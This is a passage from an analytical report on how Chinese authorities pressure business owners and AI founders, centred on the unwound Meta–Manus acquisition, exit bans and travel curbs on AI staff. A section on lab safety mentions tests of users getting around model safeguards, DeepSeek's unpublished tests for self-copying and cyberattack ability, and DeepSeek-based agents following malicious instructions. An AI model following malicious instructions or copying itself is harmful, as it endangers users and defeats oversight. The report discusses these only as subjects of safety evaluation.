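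The people interviewed for the Nikkei Asia report mainly blamed the fall in start-up funding on the separation of the American and Chinese economies. Chinese funds used to raise dollars from American universities and pension funds, invest them through offshore companies and sell the shares in New York. American scrutiny and Chinese data rules both damaged that business. Local governments replaced some of the money, but many wanted factories and jobs, which a small software company cannot provide. The 17 per cent fall in new firms that Rong and colleagues found after the 2021 platform rules is better evidence of the effect of Chinese policy than the fall in funding, because they compared industries with the same access to foreign money.

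### How owners protect themselves

Owners can protect their wealth without leaving China. One method, described in the Sarawak Tribune column, is to set up a foreign company in a relative's name and have it buy part of the Chinese business. The business then counts as a joint venture with a foreign partner and can send dividends abroad without using up the owner's personal allowance.

Richer families use offshore trusts, in which a trustee abroad holds assets for the family's benefit. AsiaOne's *China's super-rich scramble to exit offshore trusts, raise cash as taxman knocks* (2026), a Reuters report, cites an estimate that Chinese people hold about $1.7 trillion offshore. One adviser said many founders of companies listed in Hong Kong and the United States had sold shares through trusts between 2014 and 2020, mostly before the crackdown on technology companies. They may have wanted to save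 on tax, plan an inheritance or prepare for trouble.

In July 2026 Beijing gave people with income from such trusts until 22 October to declare it and set a 20 per cent tax. Officials drew up a list of people to pursue, partly from the Hurun rankings of the rich. Some owners closed their trusts, sold shares to raise cash or changed nationality. One insurance agent in Hong Kong was renouncing her mainland residency to keep her husband's money out of reach of the authorities there.

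This is evidence that pressure can drive people away, but the pressure came from a tax and affected everyone with a trust. It also suggests that moving wealth abroad gives limited protection to an owner who stays in China. The authorities could not easily seize assets in a foreign trust, but they could demand that the owner pay tax on them.

Other owners move themselves or their companies. Singapore became popular after Hong Kong's 2019 protests and the security crackdown that followed. It lost some of its appeal when a $3 billion money-laundering scandal in 2023 led banks to examine rich clients more closely. China Money Network's *Chinese Wealthy Reconsider Singapore Amid Beijing’s Offshore Wealth Scrutiny* (2026) reports that interest has revived, with Chinese buyers' enquiries about luxury homes up 35 per cent in the first half of 2026. Advisers mentioned Beijing's scrutiny of offshore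 wealth, but also conflict in the Middle East, which made Dubai less attractive, and the difficulty of settling in Japan. Carman Chan, who runs a family office, warned that moving to Singapore does not end a person's obligations to China, especially if they keep Chinese citizenship or tax status.

Founders also have commercial reasons to move to Singapore. The founder in the Nikkei Asia report who feared arbitrary fines said that others wanted residency in places like Singapore to attract American investors. Manus, the AI-agent company, moved there too. A founder with a Singapore address may therefore have moved to escape either Chinese officials or American restrictions on investing in China.

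Keeping a low profile is the easiest form of protection and the hardest to measure. Hurun's count of Chinese billionaires fell from 1,185 in 2021 to 753 in 2024. Williams suggests some rich people may have hidden their wealth better, but falling share and property prices would have reduced the count anyway. Many start-ups also keep their funding quiet now, but Li Jinxiang thinks companies selling to other businesses need less publicity than consumer apps did.

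Few sources connect any of this directly with detention. The closest is *Tomma kassor* (Colliander 2026), a Swedish summary of reporting by the Swiss newspaper NZZ. It reports that local authorities short of revenue are pressing business owners for money, sometimes by dubious methods, and that worried rich people are moving funds to Europe. But it also describes the new tax, and doesn't separate the tax's effect from that of the pressure on owners. Bao Fan's reported plan for a Singapore family office predated his detention.

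Comparing similar owners in different cities would give better evidence. If police from another province detained a well-known founder in one city, researchers could check whether other founders there were quicker than those in similar cities to register companies abroad or transfer shares to relatives. A national tax or a change in interest rates would affect all the cities, so it could not explain a difference between them. Company registers in Singapore and Hong Kong would supply some of the data.

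### Owners who stay

Most owners have stayed, and Ma came back after long periods abroad. Investors also kept backing some new companies. In 2024, while venture funding was collapsing, the AI start-up Moonshot raised $1 billion and its rival Zhipu raised $400 million.

Business owners who lack confidence may still stay in China, because it is difficult to leave with a fortune. Individuals can generally convert only $50,000 a year into foreign currency to send abroad, so moving $10 million would take 200 years. Bloomberg reported in June 2026 that emigrants get one opportunity to transfer their assets, so an owner who wants to take a fortune out legally may have to leave for good. Most founders' wealth is also in shares of their own companies, which they cannot sell quickly without lowering the price or attracting attention.

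The authorities have been closing the informal routes. In 2026 regulators acted against Hong Kong brokerages that rich mainlanders used to move money, and Hong Kong banks began to check mainland customers more carefully. The exit rules that took effect in September also cover agencies that help people emigrate. According to Sinoblawg's *China Tightened its Border Contral With New Law* (2026), these agencies must register with the immigration authorities, foreign agencies may not offer such services in China, and fines can reach five times the illegal gains. Unlike an exit ban, the agency rules make leaving harder for thousands of people unknown to officials.

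In the earlier model, all these measures make leaving harder, so we would expect fewer departures even if owners became more afraid. The number who leave is therefore a poor measure of fear in a country with strict controls. New controls can also lead people to leave before the next ones arrive, as the changes of nationality ahead of the October tax deadline suggest.

The controls restrict established owners much more than engineers who have no fortune to move and have not yet started a company. Unless officials have already placed them under an exit ban, these engineers can take a job abroad and register their first company there.

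## Founders and researchers at AI companies

The founders of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved from Beijing to Singapore before selling their company to the American firm Meta. Chinese officials then barred two of them from leaving China and ordered the parties to undo the sale. About four months after the order, Manus was independent again. This is the most direct known example of what officials can get from an AI company while they restrict the people who run it.

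### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

Xiao Hong's company, Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, was founded in 2022. It launched Manus in March 2025, and the product's quick success attracted investment from the American venture firm Benchmark, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026).

Benchmark's investment got Manus into trouble with the United States before Manus had any known trouble with China. American rules largely bar investment in Chinese AI, and the US Treasury reportedly looked into the stake. Gordon (2026), in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, suggests that Manus may have moved to Singapore because of this scrutiny, and that the move could also have helped it get advanced Nvidia chips.

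Manus's founders reportedly left for Singapore in May 2025 (The Decoder, *The startup behind Manus AI shuts down its entire China team*), and the headquarters followed that summer. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes how a Cayman Islands holding company and a Singapore operating company replaced the Beijing-centred structure. Of its 120 employees, Manus took 40 core engineers to Singapore and laid off the rest.

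In December 2025 Meta bought Manus for about $2 billion and said that the start-up would end its operations in China. Winston Ma, who teaches law at New York University, told the Wall Street Journal soon afterwards that the deal would create a new path for young Chinese AI start-ups if it closed smoothly. That prospect gave officials who wanted such companies to stay Chinese a reason to stop the sale.

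### The summons and the order

China's commerce ministry announced an investigation in January 2026. According to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, Beijing argues that correct paperwork is not enough if a frontier AI deal transfers a strategic capability. TechCrunch reported that a Chinese professor had warned on WeChat that the founders could face criminal liability if they had exported restricted technology without permission. The founders therefore had reason to worry about prosecution, as well as the deal, before anyone restricted their movements.

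In March the NDRC, the planning ministry that hosts the security review of foreign investment, summoned Xiao and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from Singapore, where they worked, to a meeting in Beijing. Both attended. Officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and then told them they could not leave China. This account comes from three unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times, as summarised in Bloomberg Law's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). Nobody has reported a ban on the third founder, Zhang Tao.

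At that point, cancellation of the sale did not yet seem certain. eWeek's *Manus Founders Blocked From Leaving China Over $2B Meta Acquisition* cites one of the newspaper's sources, who said that serious penalties for such breaches were rare and called an unwinding an "extreme outcome". Unwinding the deal would also be messy because Meta had begun to absorb Manus's software and its team of about 100. The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that negotiators discussed smaller concessions, including the founders' departure.

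On 27 April the security review office prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw it. Its one-line statement gave no detailed reasons. The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block* notes that this left Meta with little to contest. According to the Journal's unnamed sources, Meta and Manus had several weeks to restore Manus's Chinese assets to their original state and remove any transferred data and technology from Meta's systems, and they could face penalties if they failed.

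Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, discussed the order in the firm's podcast *Beijing Unwinds the Meta-Manus Deal*, which presents it as a new use of dormant powers over foreign investment. These powers belong to ordinary investment law, and the order would have had the same legal force if Xiao and Ji had been in Singapore.

### Who owns Manus now

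Meta said the deal had complied with the law, but it did not publicly fight the order. From the start of June, it shut Manus staff out of its internal data systems and stopped its own employees from using Manus on internal projects, according to *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal* (Stan, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's account of a company memo. Quartz (2026) reported that the founders explored raising about $1 billion for a buyback and might have added their own money.

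Manus's former investors then led a $2 billion purchase of its shares from Meta, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). They were Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG, once the Chinese arm of the American firm Sequoia. Manus announced on 11 August that it would separate from Meta and delete some users' data created since 29 December 2025, according to a Reuters report, *AI startup Manus to go independent again as deal with Meta unwinds* (2026). On 1 September it resumed operating independently, with Xiao, Ji and Zhang in charge.

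The exit bans appear to be over. In mid-August the Financial Times reported that officials planned to lift them. Now Finance's summary of that report, *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*, also says regulators had told Manus its operations would not be affected once it had left Meta. In October an unnamed person told Lianhe Zaobao that the restrictions on both men had ended. By then Xiao had travelled between China and Singapore, and he was in Singapore on 28 September when Manus launched a new version of its product.

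Chinese investment firms now appear to hold most of Manus, although nobody has published their exact stakes. In October its parent raised more than US$500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital and joined by Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline uses Singapore dollars. Before the buyback, reports said that Tencent might become the largest shareholder without taking control. Some of the money may still come from outside China, because firms such as IDG have long raised dollars from foreign investors.

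Manus did not move back to Beijing. Lianhe Zaobao's *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026) found in December that the company still had more than 100 employees in Singapore and had stayed in the Japanese and San Francisco markets. But it was developing a product for China, and in October it had advertised 17 jobs, all in Beijing.

### What the exit bans added to the order

Meta would have had strong reasons to comply even if both founders had been free to travel. According to its annual report, its revenue from China in 2024 was about $18 billion, nine times what it had paid for Manus, and came mostly from Chinese companies that advertise to people abroad. Semafor cites both this revenue and the exit bans to explain why Meta seemed unwilling to challenge the decision. Tencent and the other former investors also needed to stay on good terms with Chinese regulators. Meta would therefore probably have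 given up Manus even without the bans, though perhaps after a longer negotiation.

The bans may have mattered more for their effect on what the buyers got back. Much of Manus's value was in its team, most of whom were in Singapore. If Xiao and Ji had been there too, they could have stayed at Meta or left to start another company, and the Chinese investors might have paid $2 billion for a product without the people who built it. Because the bans had no known end date, both men had good reason to help arrange a buyback and run the company afterwards.

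No document or witness confirms that officials offered such a bargain, and the founders may simply have wanted their company back. After the new version came out, Xiao wrote that he had expected their journey to end as a footnote but now thought they might get to write a chapter.

The sequence fits the earlier model, in which an exit ban works best if officials impose it before giving the order. Officials also seem to have kept their promise. The bans ended within weeks of the separation, about six months after they began. By contrast, regulators fined Ant half a year after Jack Ma gave up control of it. Another founder could reasonably conclude from the Manus case that undoing a forbidden sale brings relief.

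Obeying may also have cost the founders less than they feared. Investors valued Manus at $4 billion after the October funding, or about $3.5 billion without the $500 million of new money, which is 75 per cent more than Meta had paid. The size of the founders' stake is not public, and neither is whether they had to return what they received from Meta. They could not have known in March that the company would recover so well, so their cooperation then is still evidence that the pressure worked.

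Officials could easily check the parts of the order that required shares to change hands and Manus to leave Meta's systems. It was harder to confirm that Meta had removed all of Manus's technology, and holding two founders in China did not give officials access to Meta's servers. Engineers who had worked with the Manus team for months also kept what they had learned.

Officials may find this method harder to use again, because the bans depended on Xiao and Ji travelling to Beijing when the NDRC asked them to. The next founder in Singapore who is asked may send a lawyer instead. Officials could still put pressure on relatives, investors or staff in China, but a founder who no longer has any of these there would be much harder to reach.

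### Travel controls on AI staff

Manus's founders had sold a company, but other AI entrepreneurs and researchers have faced travel limits without any known accusation against them. Almost all public information about these limits, including the latest changes reported in The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), comes from unnamed people.

| When reported | Restriction | People affected | Source |
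|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Advice to avoid the United States | Leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers | Unnamed people, Wall Street Journal |
| March 2025 | Parent company holds passports | Some DeepSeek employees | Unnamed people, The Information |
| May 2026 | Official approval for foreign travel | Selected staff at private firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba | Unnamed people, Bloomberg |
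| September 2026 | Approval even for short trips | Spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives | Unnamed people, The Business Times |

According to the Wall Street Journal, officials gave the 2025 advice partly because they feared that travellers would reveal secrets. They also worried that the United States might have executives arrested and use them in negotiations. They were thinking of 2018, when Canada detained the finance chief of the Chinese technology company Huawei at American request. Executives who travelled anyway had to report their plans beforehand and describe their meetings afterwards.

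The hedge fund that owns DeepSeek reportedly held the passports of staff at the lab. It is unclear whether officials had asked it to. The fund may have had its own reasons for keeping researchers away from foreign recruiters. Chinese government departments and state-owned firms have long held the passports of senior staff, so the practice may have spread from them to a private lab.

The 2026 approval system resembles an exit ban, except that officials can give people permission to leave. It also covers people who are not suspected of an offence, unlike the separate ban for technology breaches in Order No. 841. It is unclear whether the families of all restricted staff need permission. Officials plan to add more people over time, according to The Business Times.

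The travel restrictions seem mainly intended to keep knowledge in China, because in none of the reported cases did officials refuse a trip to make a lab change its research or delay a model's release. They could use the restrictions that way, since an official who decides whether a founder's child may study abroad has leverage over the founder, and a refusal is less conspicuous than an arrest. If a lab gave in, outsiders would probably never learn what officials had demanded.

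Extending travel restrictions to families makes it much harder for restricted people to emigrate, but it may encourage researchers who are not yet listed to leave. If a promotion could mean that a researcher's whole family needs permission to go on holiday, the researcher has a reason to take a job abroad before being promoted.

### Yu Faxin

In September 2025 Great Microwave Technology, a Shanghai-listed chip company, announced that a supervisory commission had placed its controlling owner, Yu Faxin, in liuzhi. Yu, a former Zhejiang University professor, was an expert on radio-frequency chips, which process satellite and radar signals. He is the most prominent entrepreneur in a field close to AI known to have been detained in this period.

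Yu's case is weak evidence about control over AI companies. The use of liuzhi suggests a corruption inquiry, and he could have come under suspicion through his work at a public university or through sales to military suppliers, which investigators were already examining for corruption. The company did not announce any official demand about its products or technology.

There are no public reports of the authorities detaining the head of a major Chinese AI lab. A short or secret detention is possible, particularly at unlisted labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. But their founders are famous enough that a long absence would attract attention, and both labs have kept releasing models. Zhipu and MiniMax, two other large labs, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they would have to tell investors if a chairman disappeared.

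Officials have influenced AI leaders through travel limits, meetings and warnings, but are not known to have detained any of them. They may not have needed to, or they may think detentions would do too much damage to labs that China wants to succeed.

### What labs say about safety

The Manus case involved an order about a sale, the most visible of the three orders considered earlier. An order to report safety tests truthfully would be a harder test of officials' leverage over founders. Chinese labs have made safety promises, but there is no sign that officials have threatened a founder to make a lab keep them.

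In May 2024 Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, alongside mostly Western companies. The signatories promised to publish a plan for severe risks and to explain when they would consider a risk intolerable. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed separate commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to have teams try to make their models misbehave and to be more open about safety. Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote in January 2025 that Chinese and Western companies were converging on similar promises.

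A 2025 review by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, found published policies on severe risks at 12 companies, none of them Chinese. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, published in *Nature* in September 2025, included safety tests that mainly measured harmful answers and how easily users could get around the model's safeguards. The South China Morning Post reported that month, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had also tested its models for more serious dangers, such as the ability to copy themselves or carry out cyberattacks. DeepSeek had not published those results.

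Officials would struggle to check a reassuring summary of these unpublished tests. They may have received a full and honest report in private, but there is no public evidence either way.

China's binding rules concentrate on chatbots' answers, which are easier to check. Rules from 2023 require chatbots that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment before companies offer them to people in China. A technical standard calls for companies to keep at least 2,000 test questions, many of them checking for banned political content, discrimination or other harmful answers. Regulators can test the same chatbot with their own questions, so a company that lied about its results would run a high risk of being caught.

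The Cybersecurity Law allows regulators to fine the managers directly responsible for some breaches. But no known Chinese rule makes the head of a lab personally liable for leaving an alarming result out of a safety report, and officials are not known to have detained or banned anyone for doing so. The labs' promises therefore cannot show whether personal coercion produces honest reports. If a lab has kept its promises, it may have done so to protect its reputation, to please customers or because its researchers care about the risks.

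Outside tests can partly make up for secrecy at labs that release their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. In September 2025 a US government testing centre found that agents built on a DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions. The centre belongs to a rival government, but other researchers can download the weights and repeat much of the work. Such tests raise the chance of catching a lab that misrepresents a released model, but they cannot uncover an experiment the lab kept secret.

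### No known limit on training

There is no public case of Chinese officials ordering a lab to limit the computing power used in a training run, so it is unknown whether threatening a founder would make a lab comply. The 2023 rules on generative AI do not apply to research on models that a company has not offered to the public in China.

In the nearest example, the Financial Times reported in August 2025, again citing unnamed people, that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. After repeated technical problems, even with Huawei engineers helping on site, DeepSeek used Nvidia chips for training and Huawei's for running the finished model.

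This was encouragement, not an order, and the report did not mention any threat to DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. But the case illustrates a difficulty with technical orders. When a lab says it cannot train on Huawei chips, officials have to decide whether the chips are inadequate or the lab has not tried hard enough. Huawei's engineers could help them judge this in a way that an exit ban on Liang could not.

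Officials have more influence over the supply of chips. They can discourage companies from buying a particular chip, then check imports, invoices and data centres. This would make large training runs harder. It puts pressure on companies and suppliers without officials having to restrict any founder's liberty.

### Founders who leave and labs that stay

The Manus investigation worried other founders before officials ordered the sale undone. Yang and Osawa, in *China’s Probe of Meta’s Manus Purchase Sends Startups Scrambling*, describe AI founders as "jittery" and report that some start-ups were considering leaving China or moving part of their operations to Singapore, while others were happy to stay. DIGITIMES Asia's *Meta's Manus deal further exacerbates Chinese startups' exodus to Singapore and US* treats an exodus as already under way.

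Neither report establishes how many founders have left. Founders who are considering a move may never leave, and those who do may have commercial reasons. To isolate the effect of the exit bans, researchers would need to compare registrations of new AI companies in Singapore before and after March 2026, and separate founders who already lived abroad from those who had just left China.

Gordon expects founders to set up overseas from the start. This is reasonable because Beijing's claim over Manus rested on the company's Chinese origins. Officials have a weaker claim over a founder who registers a company abroad, hires there and never develops technology in China. A founder who builds a product in Beijing and moves it to Singapore just before a sale now faces much greater risk. The Manus case may therefore reduce late departures and encourage early ones, which officials would find harder to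 detect.

The Decoder reports that people with stakes in Chinese AI companies warned that orders like this one could scare away foreign investors. The Chinese government may tolerate this, or even want it. Bloomberg reported in April that officials were considering requiring AI companies to get approval before taking American money, and that Moonshot and ByteDance had already received warnings.

Warnings alone seem to have changed some companies' behaviour. According to RSIS, officials warned the founders of AI firms in March against transferring talent abroad, and the start-up MicoMind then distanced itself from American businesses. RSIS interprets the official position as barring companies from taking AI capability out of the country. The Manus bans, which became public the same month, probably made the warnings more believable. But MicoMind's change was easy for outsiders to see, and the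 company may also have expected trouble from the American side.

The labs that stayed have continued to advance. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, comes from Moonshot, one of the companies reportedly warned about American investment. The travel controls and the Manus case may have created fear, but they did not stop Moonshot from building a model close to the frontier.

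One reason may be that Chinese labs can recruit at home. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, found that more than half of the researchers named on DeepSeek's papers had never left China to study or work. They saw this as a sign that China could develop leading AI researchers without American universities. Travel limits may bother such people less than someone with a career, friends and a home abroad. Large Chinese funding rounds also give founders a reason to stay. Xiao said that Manus received more than 1,000 CVs within a day of its September launch.

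However, a three-month gap is weak evidence that coercion does no harm, because nobody knows how large the gap would be if researchers could travel freely and founders could sell to foreign buyers. Cheap power, better algorithms and competition between Chinese labs could have outweighed the damage. Researchers who left in 2026 might also have contributed most to models due in 2028 if they had stayed, so the effect of their leaving would not show yet.

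The strong performance of these labs also doesn't show that they obey orders that are hard to check. Moonshot wants to build better models and the government wants it to succeed, so the two rarely have reason to disagree about research. A real test of the government's leverage would be ordering a leading lab to stop a promising training run while its competitors continued.
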